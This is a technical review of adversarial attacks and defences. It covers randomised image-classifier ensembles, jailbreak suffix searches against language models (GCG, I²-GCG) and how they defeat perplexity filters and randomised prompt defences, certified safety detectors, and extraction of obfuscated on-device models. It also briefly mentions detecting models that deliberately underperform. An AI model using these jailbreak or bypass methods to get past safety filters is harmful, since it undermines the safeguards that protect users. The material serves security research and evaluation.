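A defender who always runs model 1 loses every time, because the attacker submits A. If the defender runs model 1 with probability α, A succeeds with probability α and B with probability 1 − α. The attacker knows α and submits whichever is more likely to succeed, so the defender should set α to 1/2, which halves the attacker's success rate.

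But if a change C also fools both models, the attacker submits C and α makes no difference. Mixing therefore helps on an image only when the attacker can fool each model separately but no single change fools both.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, extended this to a whole dataset. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of images on which the best possible attack fools model 1 and model 2, and let p be the share on which it can fool either model but not both at once. With an even split, the attacker's average success rate is

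η = (η₁ + η₂ − p) / 2

This is lower than the rate against the better model exactly when p > |η₁ − η₂|. With two models, the defender can always do as well as possible by splitting evenly or using only one model. As α varies, the success rate follows two straight lines that meet at α = 1/2, so its minimum is there or at one of the ends.

Suppose an attacker can fool each of two models on half of all images. If every successful change transfers from one model to the other, p is 0 and mixing the models leaves robust accuracy at 50%. If p is 0.1, robust accuracy rises to 55%. Even if nothing transfers, it reaches only 75%, because an attacker who targets one model still succeeds whenever the defender runs that model.

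### The attack on randomised ensembles

Pinot and colleagues trained their first model adversarially and their second on adversarial examples made against the first. They tested the ensemble with projected gradient descent on the two models' average loss, and its robust accuracy seemed to be about 15 percentage points higher than that of one adversarially trained model. This attack is expectation over transformation without sampling error, because the attacker can compute the average over two models exactly.

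In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed that this attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists. Suppose moving an image 0.9 units east fools model 1, moving it 0.9 units north fools model 2, and the attacker may move it one unit in total. The attack follows the average gradient, which points north-east. One unit in that direction is only 0.71 units east and 0.71 units north, which fools neither model, so the ensemble appears perfectly robust. Moving the image one unit east would have fooled the ensemble half the time. If the two gradients point in opposite directions with equal strength, they cancel and the attack never moves the image.

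More computation doesn't fix this. When Dbouk and Shanbhag gave the averaging attack ten random restarts, the ensemble's measured robust accuracy rose from 61.10% to 62.95%. The restarts found images with a higher average loss, but that can come from lowering both models' confidence without making either misclassify the image.

Their own attack, ARC, goes through the models one at a time, starting with the one the defender uses most. For each model, it finds the nearest decision boundary from the gradients and adds enough of a push in that direction to cross it. It then scales the total change back to the permitted size and keeps the result only if the ensemble's expected accuracy has not risen. ARC repeats this over many small steps. These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

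| Network | One adversarially trained model | Ensemble, averaging attack | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

In every row the ensemble turned out to be worse than its first model alone. Another group broke the same defence independently in 2022.

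The two-model game shows that the 61.10% robust accuracy was impossible. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag's later paper, an attacker can fool the second model on every image, and the ensemble ran the first model about 90% of the time. An attacker could fool the first model on 54.34% of images. Targeting the first model on those images succeeds 90% of the time, and targeting the second model on the rest succeeds 10% of the time. The average success rate is 53.5%, even if no change ever fools both models, so robust accuracy could not have been above 46.5%.

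Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested an ensemble of three publicly available models that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each model correctly classified about 87% of the adversarial examples made against the others. When each model was equally likely to be chosen, the ensemble had 43.36% robust accuracy under the averaging attack but only 14.88% under ARC, which means ARC's images fooled about 2.6 of the three models on average. An ordinary attack on one model does not search for a change that also fools the others, so its failure to transfer is weak evidence that no such change exists. This result is relevant to any defence that relies on poor transfer, including random precision, which needs a test that searches for one change that works at every precision.

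### What better training adds

Dbouk and Shanbhag then tried to build a randomised ensemble that would withstand ARC. Their method, BARRE, trains each new model on adversarial examples made against the whole mixture, including the new model itself. The table below shows the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last row is for a rival method that runs all four models and combines their scores.

| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Models run per query |
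|---|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained model | 80.96% | 48.72% | 1 |
| Random choice among four, trained independently | 80.99% | 51.43% | 1 |
| Random choice among four, trained with BARRE | 83.54% | 52.13% | 1 |
| All four models combined | 85.07% | 52.15% | 4 |

The gain seems real but small. Independent training from different starting points provides 2.7 of BARRE's 3.4 points. If all four models were as robust as the first and no change ever fooled two of them, the same theory would allow about 87% robust accuracy, so the models evidently share most of their weaknesses. The fixed ensemble is just as robust as the random one, so the main benefit of random choice here is using a quarter of the computation.

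### Repeated attempts

All these accuracies count one attempt per image. An attacker who can submit the same image again gets a new draw each time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 10%:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 44 | 99% |

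A 10% success rate over a thousand test images might mean that every image works one time in ten, or that a hundred images always work and the rest never do. Retrying the same image helps the attacker a great deal, but only in the first case. Most published tables don't distinguish between the two.

In a four-model randomised ensemble, an image that fools only one model counts as 75% correct. An attacker who submits it ten times has a 94% chance of fooling the ensemble at least once. A fixed ensemble that classifies the image correctly will do so every time.

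Lucas and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that randomness can directly make a defence more vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying, and is often unnecessary for robustness. Suppose a noisy model misclassifies an attacked image in 10% of draws. A majority vote over 21 draws would be wrong about one time in a million. If the defender fixes those 21 draws permanently, the attacker can no longer succeed by resubmitting the image, but can now design a new attack against the fixed copies.

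Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness wherever possible, in both testing and deployment. If a defence uses randomness, they want its designers to evaluate a deterministic version too. Such an evaluation would have been useful for several of the noisy designs.

Whether repetition matters depends on the application. A phone that locks after five failed face scans gives an attacker few draws, while a website that accepts unlimited uploads gives them as many as they like. A defender could compute the random choice from the image, so that an identical image always goes to the same model, but changing one pixel by one brightness step would usually give the attacker a new draw.

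### Secret keys

A fixed secret key avoids these repeated draws. An attacker who knows everything but the key can still train models with other keys and look for a change that fools all of them, which amounts to averaging over keys. This takes a lot of compute because each guessed key may require training a new classifier.

An attacker who has the defended classifier's weights can do better. The defender trained those weights on images transformed with the real key, so they contain information about it. The attacker can guess the missing transformation and apply it to ordinary training images. If the classifier then labels them correctly, the guess is probably a good one.

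In 2022, Rusu, Calian, Gowal and Hadsell described an attack on secret transformations called Parametric Bypass Approximation. The attacker puts a trainable network in place of the secret transformation, freezes the classifier, and trains the substitute until the two together classify images correctly. The attacker then follows gradients through both networks. The substitute has to give useful gradients but doesn't have to reproduce the key. The attack invalidated the block-wise image scrambling defence from 2020, which earlier tests had suggested was strongly robust.

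Rusu and colleagues also proposed a keyed defence, LINAC. For each image, it trains a small network to predict each pixel's colour from its position, then gives the classifier that network's internal activations instead of the pixels. The key is the random seed that sets the small network's starting weights and training, so an attacker without the seed gets different activations from the same image. LINAC resisted the new attack in their tests on CIFAR-10, which is encouraging but limited evidence because the same people designed both the attack and the defence. LINAC loses its protection if the seed leaks, and replacing the seed means training a new classifier.

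### Attackers who can only query

Randomness is more useful against an attacker who has no weights and must work out a direction from the model's outputs. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) multiply the logits (a classifier's raw class scores, before it converts them to probabilities) by a new random number m for each query. Since m is positive, the top class never changes and accuracy stays the same. The ratio between the probabilities of two classes becomes

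p′ᵢ / p′ⱼ = (pᵢ / pⱼ)ᵐ

If a model assigns two classes probabilities of 60% and 40%, m = 0.5 changes the higher probability to 55% and m = 10 changes it to 98%. An attacker who alters a few pixels and sees the score fall can't tell whether the pixels or the scaling caused the drop.

With up to 10,000 queries per image and an ε of 12.75/255, the gradient-free Square attack fooled an undefended ResNet-18 on all the CIFAR-10 images tested. Its success rate fell to 59.85% with m between 0.5 and 10, and to 43.05% with m between 0.5 and 1,000. Averaging 100 queries at each step raised these rates to 74.07% and 73.24%, so the wider range then made little difference. The averaged score differs from the true score, but with two classes it still falls whenever the gap between their true logits narrows, which is nearly all the attacker needs.

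An attacker may be able to get around the defence with less computation. In the setting that Dashtbani and colleagues describe, the model returns the scaled logits. If the true logits are 4, 3 and 0, the top class leads the second by 1 and the third by 4, a ratio of 0.25. Scaling by 10 turns the leads into 10 and 40, and the ratio is still 0.25. The ratio reaches zero exactly when the second class catches up, so an attacker could try to lower it without averaging. Dashtbani and colleagues' adaptive tests against logit scaling used averaging and did not include this approach. Returning only rounded probabilities would make this attack harder, particularly at large m, where most probabilities round to zero.

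Logit scaling doesn't change the predicted label, so it does almost nothing against attacks that use only the label, though these usually need many more queries. It also makes the reported confidence less reliable. The average calibration error, which is the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrow range and to 4.5% with the wide one. Logit scaling offers no protection once the weights have leaked, because the attacker can run the model without the scaling.

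Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, replace the random scaling with a fixed distortion, which an attacker can't remove by averaging. Their defence computes how the logits respond to the input and adjusts the returned probabilities to point an attacker in a misleading direction. On an ImageNet classifier, the better of two adaptive attacks succeeded on 30.12% of images against this defence, compared with 36.19% against logit scaling. The two defences share an author.

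The comparison probably overstates how well the new method works, because Javeri and colleagues did not design an attack against their own distortion. One of the attacks they used was averaging, which has no randomness to remove from a deterministic defence, and the other came from earlier work against a different defence. The new method also changes the returned probabilities more than logit scaling does, by an average total of 0.58 compared with 0.33, and adds about 15% to inference time.

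### Storage, training and switching

A randomised ensemble of M models needs M times the storage of a single model. Four copies of ResNet-18 need about 180 megabytes at 32-bit precision, which is manageable even on a phone. Four language models with 7 billion 16-bit weights each would need 56 gigabytes. If only one fits in GPU memory, the defender must copy in 14 gigabytes whenever the choice changes, which takes more than half a second at 25 gigabytes per second. A server that processes queries in batches would also have to split each batch among the models.

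Training also takes more computation. BARRE attacks every existing model while it trains the next, so four models need about 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units of attack computation, compared with 4 for independent training. Morphence has to train a new pool before the old one expires, and it runs the whole pool on each query to find the most confident model. Random precision needs only one set of weights plus a little extra data for each precision, but switching has low overhead only if the hardware runs every precision efficiently. LINAC stores one classifier and never switches, but it has to train a small network for every image it classifies.

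## Language models and optimised prompts

Gradients work well against image classifiers because an attacker can change every pixel of an image by a tiny amount. A language model's input consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so an attacker has to swap whole tokens. This makes gradients less useful, and averaging over random draws takes much more computation.

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with one. Some jailbreaks append a suffix, often gibberish, to an ordinary request. In 2023 Zou and colleagues published GCG, the best-known automatic search for such suffixes. The attacker picks an agreeable opening for the answer, such as "Sure", and uses the weights to compute the probability that the model will produce it. The attacker uses the gradient of this probability to identify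 token swaps that might make the opening more likely. The gradient is only accurate for small changes, and swapping a token is a large one, so the attacker also runs the model on many candidate swaps, keeps the best one and repeats.

### Why averaging is expensive

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used a search of this kind with 512 candidates per step. A hundred steps took 51,200 model runs and about 11 minutes per prompt on a data-centre GPU. If the defence is random, the attacker can use expectation over transformation and score each candidate over several draws. With 20 draws, the same search would need about a million runs and 3.7 hours per prompt. Each step would take 10,240 forward passes, whereas a gradient step on an image with 20 draws takes 20 forward and backward passes.

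The attacker also can't easily use fewer draws. On an image, errors from many small steps tend to cancel, but a token search has to pick one swap from hundreds of candidates, and the swap with the best measured score may just have had a lucky draw. Suppose 511 of the swaps do nothing and one improves the true score by a full standard deviation of the noise. If the attacker tries each swap once, with its own random draw, the good swap scores best only about 3% of the time. With 20 draws for each swap, this rises to about 91%.

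### I²-GCG against fixed and random defences

Chen and colleagues built a stronger attack, I²-GCG, and tested it on 50 harmful requests with suffixes of 20 tokens. Four of the defences it faced were deterministic. A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, which catches most gibberish. ICD adds examples of refusals to the prompt, Self-reminder adds an instruction to behave responsibly, and PAT adds defensive text tuned in advance.

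The other three defences randomise the prompt. "Uniform" has a 25% chance of replacing each token with a random one, and "Absorb" uses a blank instead. A second model then tries to repair the text before the language model reads it. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and combines the responses.

The table gives the share of requests that Llama-3-8B still refused:

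| Defence | Attacker optimises on the bare model | Attacker optimises through the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 0% |
| ICD | 100% | 0% |
| Self-reminder | 98% | 0% |
| PAT | 100% | 0% |
| Uniform | 100% | 82% |
| Absorb | 100% | 80% |
| SmoothLLM | not reported | 64% |

The middle column approximates an attacker who has a hosted model's leaked weights but doesn't know what defences the host has added. Every defence looks excellent in that column, but the deterministic ones fail completely once the attacker includes the defence in the search. Two other models gave nearly the same results, except that one score was 2% instead of zero.

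In 2023, Jain and colleagues concluded that optimising text took too much computation for attackers to adapt to simple defences such as perplexity filtering, and *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) repeats this view. It no longer holds, at least for perplexity filters, because the I²-GCG attack got past the filter on 99.3% of attempts after 500 steps.

Most of the improvement came from optimising against the model with its filter in place. With 100 steps, the success rate against the filter was 88%. It fell to 8% when Chen and colleagues optimised on the bare model, and to 9.3% when they didn't ensure that the model received exactly the tokens they had optimised, since a stray space can change how software splits text into tokens.

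I²-GCG also drops gradients and chooses the candidate swaps at random. Bringing the gradients back lowered the success rate to 42.7%, although the three runs varied from 4% to 82%. A defence that only spoiled gradients would therefore have done little against I²-GCG. The attacker needs the weights to run a private copy of the model tens of thousands of times and see the probability of each token.

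The scores depend on a crude judge, which counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of ten refusal phrases. It doesn't check whether the reply is harmful. It would count one of Chen and colleagues' examples as a jailbreak even though the repair step had changed a request to "hack into" a corporate network into a request to "log into" it, and the model explained how to log in.

This may partly explain why Vicuna-7B refused less often with a defence than without one when the attack used a longer, more natural prompt and didn't search for a suffix. It refused 66% of these requests with no defence, but only 16% with Uniform and 30% with Absorb. Another possible explanation is that random changes to the prompt make the model worse at recognising a harmful request.

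### A loose upper bound

Worst-case robustness is the share of requests for which no permitted suffix works. An attack can only give an upper bound on it, because the search may miss a suffix that works. For the deterministic defences the upper bound is almost zero, so their worst-case robustness must also be almost zero. For the randomised defences the upper bound is 80%, which Chen and colleagues consider far too high.

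One reason is that the noise stopped the I²-GCG search from converging reliably, even with 1,000 steps. They also think that Absorb scores higher than SmoothLLM because its greater randomness makes it harder to attack with current methods, and that it may not be any safer in practice.

Their other reason is that a detector protected by Absorb classifies a harmful request as safe when they add "do not answer this question", a suffix that anyone could write. This shows that a short suffix can change the detector's classification and that the search failed to find it. The result is weaker evidence of a successful jailbreak because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere, a request that asks for no answer is arguably harmless.

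Some of the evidence for SmoothLLM comes from attacks completed before the defence was applied, as it did for some noisy image classifiers. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters can reduce its success rate to below 1%, but the attack that produced those suffixes was run without the random changes.

### What certification guarantees

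A lower bound must hold for every possible suffix, including those no search has found. Chen and colleagues use randomised smoothing to obtain one for a safety detector, a model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. The defender makes many noisy copies of a prompt, runs the detector on each, and rejects the prompt if the share labelled unsafe exceeds a threshold τ.

The argument is easiest to follow for Absorb, which blanks out each token with probability β. Suppose the attacker changes d tokens. With probability βᵈ, the noise blanks out all d of them, and the detector sees exactly what it could have seen from the original prompt. In every other case, assume the worst, that the detector labels the attacked prompt safe. If p is the share of noisy copies of the original prompt that the detector labels unsafe, the share for the attacked prompt is at least

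p − (1 − βᵈ)

With β = 0.1 and p = 0.95, this guarantees 5% after one changed token and nothing after two. No method can prove a better bound for Absorb from p alone, because some detector with that p would do exactly this badly. Uniform needs a longer calculation but gives similar results when the vocabulary is large.

Such small guarantees are useful only if the threshold, τ, is tiny. Chen and colleagues set τ to 0.000046, so about one unsafe label in 22,000 noisy copies is enough to reject a prompt. They chose this value because the detector had found nothing unsafe in 100,000 noisy copies of a benign prompt, which puts the true rate of unsafe labels for that prompt below τ with 99% confidence. They checked the value on a limited set of benign prompts, so false alarms on others remain possible. At a threshold of 0.1, the average guarantee fell to zero tokens.

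With the tiny threshold, a detector based on GPT-4o and protected by Uniform still flagged a harmful prompt after an average of 2.02 token changes anywhere in it. This is close to the most that could be expected on short prompts, because Chen and colleagues estimate that changing about three well-chosen tokens is enough to remove the harmful meaning.

In a separate test for suffixes, they left the first ten tokens of the prompt untouched, added padding at the end, and randomised everything after the tenth token with β = 0.25. The average guarantee for a Llama-3-8B detector was 6.41 token changes with Uniform and 6.57 with Absorb. Absorb's result is close to the maximum the formula allows. Even if the detector labelled every noisy copy of the original prompt unsafe, the guarantee would stop at seven tokens, because 0.25⁸ is below τ. It therefore can't cover the 20-token suffixes in the attack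 experiments, where true robustness could be anywhere below the roughly 80% that remained after I²-GCG. The comparison is also loose, because the attack experiments measured refusals by a language model and the certificate is for a detector.

More noise can raise the certified number of changes without making the detector more useful. At β = 1, that number is infinite in the suffix test, because the noise destroys everything after the tenth token and leaves the attacker nothing to influence.

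The certificate also applies only to the average over many draws. A prompt just above the threshold passes a single noisy check more than 99.99% of the time, so the defender would have to run the detector on about 100,000 copies to be 99% sure of catching it. Chen and colleagues used a million copies per prompt, and their full set of measurements took about two weeks on eight GPUs.

### Randomising the model itself

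All of these defences randomise the prompt and keep the language model's parameters fixed. Chen and colleagues suggest that the same kind of certificate could in principle cover random changes to parameters, such as dropout, but they don't develop one. A limited search found no published defence that redraws a language model's parameters at each inference, though one may well exist.

Some recent defences come close. The detector in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. It tries different amounts of noise until the model refuses or a search budget runs out, and treats a refusal as a sign of a jailbreak. Lin and colleagues report that it withstands adaptive attacks. The two attacks they adapted, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, use another language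 model to rewrite prompts and don't optimise through the noise, so they are weaker than the attacks someone with the weights could run.

*Snare* (2026) changes the parameters only once, by fine-tuning the model so that suffix searches get stuck on candidates that look promising but don't work. The reported success rate of suffix attacks falls below 0.01%, with no extra computation at inference. The defence is close to a deliberate version of the obfuscated gradients that misled evaluators of image classifiers. The paper reports that it withstands adaptive attacks, but an independent attack would be much better evidence.

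In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), the defended model skips some of its layers at inference. The selection is deterministic and based on how strongly each layer reacts to jailbreak prompts, so an attacker who has the weights and the scoring method can work out which layers will run. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) lists moving-target defences for language models and notes that they require a lot of computation.

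Random changes inside a language model may also weaken the safety training the defender wants to protect. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added Gaussian noise to the activations of several open-weight models and gave them harmful requests. The noise alone raised the rate of harmful outputs by up to 27%. The exception was Qwen2.5, which went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent text or no output as the noise increased.

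The noise also affected other abilities. A reasoning model solved 4 of 15 competition mathematics problems without noise and about as many at a noise level of 0.005, but averaged only 0.8 correct answers at 0.008. A defender would need a noise level that disrupts attacks while leaving both refusals and reasoning intact, and the usable range seems narrow.

Shahani and Scheutz cite 2024 work by Tice and colleagues, who added noise to language models' weights to detect models that deliberately underperform. The method relies on noise affecting trained-in behaviour differently from underlying ability. This is a bad sign for a defence meant to preserve refusals, since refusals are also trained in.

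### Leaked weights and open weights

If a hosted model's weights leak, the company still runs the service and makes the random draws used to obfuscate the parameters. The thief can develop an attack prompt on a private copy, but has to submit it to a server that uses a new draw. The thief may eventually get a favourable draw by retrying, though the company can limit queries, close accounts or change the defence.

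Randomness on the server protects only the hosted service. A thief who just wants harmful answers can get them from the stolen copy, without the host's defences. The randomness matters when the attacker wants something the copy doesn't have, such as another customer's data or the tools the hosted model can use.

With an open-weight model, the person holding the weights also runs the software. If the developer includes random noise in that software, that person can delete the noise or fix the random seed. They can also fine-tune the model, which is a problem for safeguards built into the weights, such as the one in *Snare*.

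Safeguards in open weights have not proved durable. Shahani and Scheutz tested a Llama-3.1-8B model that DeepSeek had trained further on the outputs of its R1 reasoning model to improve reasoning. The model gave unsafe replies to 71% of harmful requests, compared with the 1% they give for the model before that training. They also cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless tasks can weaken safety behaviour by 15–30%, and that a very small amount of harmful training data can do serious damage.

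Attackers can also jailbreak many open-weight models without changing their weights. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 100% success rate on all 40 safety-trained models tested, which ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

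## Models disguised inside mobile apps

A model that ships inside an app is already on the attacker's own phone, so they don't have to break into a server to get its weights, as they would with a hosted model. They can read every file in the app, run the app as often as they like, and inspect or change its memory while it runs. Unless the developer uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), the attacker can reach everything on the phone.

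### From app file to differentiable copy

The most common format for models on phones is TensorFlow Lite (TFLite). *ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes how easily these models can be extracted. Free tools unpack the app, which usually contains the model as a separate file ending in .tflite. The layout of these files is public, so another tool can turn the file into a readable list of layers, connections and weights.

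TFLite runs models but does not compute gradients, which makes a direct white-box attack harder. Attackers get around this by converting the model to a format that supports gradients. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mobile AI security, describes two tools that automate the conversion, REOM and TIM. The attacker can then use the same gradient attacks as on any other network.

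*NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a study by Sun and colleagues in which 41% of apps with machine learning left their models unprotected. Models could still be extracted from 66% of the apps that did use protection or encryption. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) explains why encryption is not enough. The phone has to decrypt the model before running it, so an attacker with privileged access can insert code into the running app (instrumentation) and copy the model as it loads.

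### ModelObfuscator's five changes

ModelObfuscator disguises the model file and builds a modified TFLite library that can still run it. It makes five changes to the model's operators, which are TFLite's individual processing steps, such as a convolution:

- Renaming gives every operator a random name, so "Conv2D" might become "Tozwyu". Two convolutions get different names.
- Parameter encapsulation moves the weights out of the model file and into the library's compiled code.
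- Structure obfuscation writes false output sizes into the file. The modified library ignores them.
- Shortcut injection adds connections between layers that the library also ignores.
- Extra-layer injection adds operators that have no effect on the final output.

Zhou, Gao and colleagues tested five existing extraction tools on ten models. Three convert TFLite files to other formats, one reads the file's data directly, and the fifth, Smart App Attack, searches the web for a public model that resembles the one in the app. Smart App Attack found a match for eight of the ten unprotected models. Encapsulation alone reduced this to two, and the full set of changes defeated all five tools.

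The outputs did not change. Average time per input rose from 108.8 to 110.2 milliseconds, and memory use rose from 62 to 75 megabytes. Renaming requires a separate copy of the library code for each operator, so the model and library together grew by 3 to 60 megabytes.

These tests show that existing software can't read the disguised file, which is a much weaker result than resisting an attacker who knows the design. Three standard gradient attacks also failed, but only because the attack software couldn't load the model. The disguised model computes the same function as the original, so it has the same adversarial examples. Zhou, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could reverse-engineer the compiled library, though they expect this to take a lot of manual work.

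### Watching the operators run

A year later, several of the same researchers automated the attack. *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents DLModelExplorer, a tool that records what each operator does while the app runs. This works because the library has to assemble a convolution's correct weights in memory before it can multiply by them, however well the file hides them.

DLModelExplorer first runs made-up inputs through the model and records which library function handles each operator. The random names don't prevent this, because the library uses the same names to find its own code. The tool then inserts code where each function loads its weights to save those weights to a file.

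To find the fake operators, the tool replaces one operator at a time with a function that returns its input unchanged. If the model's final output stays the same, the operator was fake. Finally, the tool works out what the remaining operators do. It identifies those with weights from the sizes of their inputs, outputs and weights. For the others, it runs known operators on the same inputs until one gives the same output.

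On the same ten models, DLModelExplorer recovered 98.76% of the weights and distinguished real operators from fake ones with 99.89% accuracy. It took 5 to 20 minutes per model.

### DynaMO's coupled operators

DynaMO tries to keep the correct weights out of memory. It multiplies a layer's weights by a secret number *a*, then builds the matching division into the weights of a later operator, which it chooses at random. If it divided the layer's output by *a* immediately afterwards, the attacker would notice the extra division and read *a* from it.

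This example uses three layers with no non-linear steps between them, with a = 0.5 and the input (1, 1). Each pair of brackets in a weight matrix encloses one row.

| | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 weights | (2, 1), (0, 3) | (1, 0.5), (0, 1.5) |
| Layer 1 biases | (1, 2) | (0.5, 1) |
| Layer 1 output | (4, 5) | (2, 2.5) |
| Layer 2 weights | (1, 0), (1, 1) | (1, 0), (1, 1) |
| Layer 2 biases | (2, −4) | (1, −2) |
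| Layer 2 output | (6, 5) | (3, 2.5) |
| Layer 3 weights | (4, −2) | (8, −4) |
| Layer 3 bias | 5 | 5 |
| Layer 3 output | 24 − 10 + 5 = 19 | 24 − 10 + 5 = 19 |

DynaMO halves the weights of layer 1 and doubles those of layer 3. It also halves the biases in layers 1 and 2, because everything on the path between the coupled operators has to shrink by the same factor. The last bias stays at 5, since the network adds it after restoring the scale.

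Convolutional networks usually have a ReLU after each convolution, and many mobile models use a version that also caps the output, often at 6. The cap interferes with scaling, so DynaMO inserts an extra layer that multiplies by 1/a and applies the cap again. For example, the original network would cap a value of 10 at 6. With a = 0.5, the disguised network has 5 instead, which is below the cap, and the extra layer doubles it to 10 and caps it at 6. This works only if a is below 1. With a = 2, an original value of 4 would become 8, the first cap would cut it to 6, and halving would give 3 instead of 4.

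These inserted layers affect the final output, so DLModelExplorer can no longer identify them by copying their input to their output. In Zhou, Chen and colleagues' tests, it identified only 0.5% of the inserted operators, and the share of weights it recovered fell to 52.52%.

The largest error in the outputs averaged about one part in seven million. On a Xiaomi phone, the average time per input rose from 73.9 to 74.8 milliseconds, but the timing tests used 20 extra layers, while the security tests used up to 30. Memory use rose from 58 to 75 megabytes. Nearly all of that increase came from ModelObfuscator's changes, which DynaMO applies first.

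### An attacker who knows about the coupling

Zhou, Chen and colleagues also checked that DynaMO still defeats the older extraction tools. But they did not adapt DLModelExplorer to look for coupled operators, so their tests did not include an adaptive attack on DynaMO.

The recovery rate is also a poor measure of whether an attacker can steal the model. DLModelExplorer counts a weight as recovered only if it matches the original to within 0.0001. The disguised weights in the example fail this test but still form a complete, working model. An attacker who copies every layer, including the inserted ones, gets a model with the same outputs and gradients as the original. Mistaking an inserted layer for a real one doesn't hurt the attacker, because the copy needs that layer to work.

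An attacker who wants the original weights probably has only a little more work to do. An inserted layer that restores the scale only multiplies every value by the same number, 1/a, and applies the cap. A trained layer is very unlikely to look like this, so the attacker can identify the inserted one and read the factor from its weights.

The restoring factor is harder to see inside a trained layer, but DynaMO multiplies the whole layer by one number, which leaves the ratios between its weights unchanged. In the example, the non-zero weights 2, 1 and 3 become 1, 0.5 and 1.5. Zhou, Chen and colleagues say that attackers can't detect the scaling unless they know the original weights. An attacker who finds the public checkpoint knows them approximately, and can estimate the factor by comparing thousands of weights. Related public models are often available. Huang and colleagues report that Smart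 App Attack succeeded against 38 of 53 Android apps whose developers had adapted an existing model.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues compare DynaMO to homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process encrypted data without the key. The comparison is loose because a DynaMO app contains both the scaled weights and the weights that restore the result.

A limited search for attacks from 2025 and 2026 found none designed for coupled operators. The closest thing to an independent test is in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* by Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), who ran DLModelExplorer on DynaMO and recovered 51.6% of the weights. Their result supports the original measurement but has the same limitations.

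Song and colleagues built their own scheme, KeyObf, on the same kind of coupling. It raised average inference time across six image classifiers from 209 to 391 milliseconds, and nearly all of the increase came from the disguise rather than the key system they added. The models and code differ from DynaMO's, but the result suggests that the small slowdown on the Xiaomi phone may not carry over to other implementations.

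### Secrets supplied when the model loads

KeyObf splits the restoring factor between the app and the user's key file. If a is 0.25, the network has to multiply by 4 to restore the scale, so the app might contain 0.2 and the key file 20, whose product is 4. Each output channel gets its own split. Someone who copies the app without a key file can't run the model correctly, even after bypassing the check for a valid key. With the key, the obfuscated models had an average accuracy of 71.38%, compared with 71.39% for the original models.

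This protects against people who never had access, but not against a customer with a debugger. Song and colleagues assume that authorised users may analyse the model file but otherwise follow the rules. The library must decrypt the missing factors into ordinary memory to run the model, and instrumentation could copy them from there. Every customer's key file contains the same factors, so one dishonest customer could unlock the model for everyone by sharing them.

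MindSpore, Huawei's machine-learning framework, ships a similar option. *Dynamic Model Obfuscation*, a guide for MindSpore 2.0, describes two modes. In the first, the developer chooses a random seed and the proportion of the network to disguise, such as 80%. The app has to supply the same seed when it loads the model, or the results are wrong.

In the second mode, the developer supplies a short function that takes two numbers from inside the network and always gives the same yes-or-no answer. One of the guide's examples checks whether |x₁| + |x₂| is less than zero, which is never true. Programmers call such a function an opaque predicate because someone reading the code may not realise that its answer is fixed. The app has to supply the function again when it loads the model. According to the guide, this mode is more secure but harder to set up, and it runs only on CPUs.

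The guide shows that the disguised model gives the same results as the original when the seed is correct, but reports no attempt to attack it. There are more than nine quintillion possible seeds, so guessing the right one is impractical. But an app that works offline has to contain the seed or function, or at least hold it in memory when it loads the model. Zhou, Chen and colleagues make the same objection, although they did not test an attack on MindSpore. The option is still useful if someone steals the model file without the app.

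### NNSplitter's few hundred wrong weights

*NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) changes a few hundred weights so that the exposed model is useless. It stores the data for correcting them in a trusted execution environment (TEE), to keep that data secret even from someone who can read the rest of the phone's memory.

The TEE may have only about 10 megabytes of memory for such applications, so NNSplitter changes only weights whose original values take little memory to store. These weights were all almost equal to a constant c, which is close to zero. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, c is −0.0012 and the eligible weights lie within 0.00008 of it. The TEE can store c once, along with the positions of the changed weights, so 300 changes need only 301 stored numbers.

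Most weights near zero matter little, so NNSplitter has to find the few places where a change does the most damage. A controller learns by trial and error which filters (groups of weights that each produce one output channel) to alter. An optimiser then sets new values that make the model as inaccurate as possible but stay within the network's normal range, so they don't stand out.

| Network and dataset | Weights changed | Original accuracy | Exposed model | Same number changed at random | Restored by the TEE |
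|---|---|---|---|---|---|
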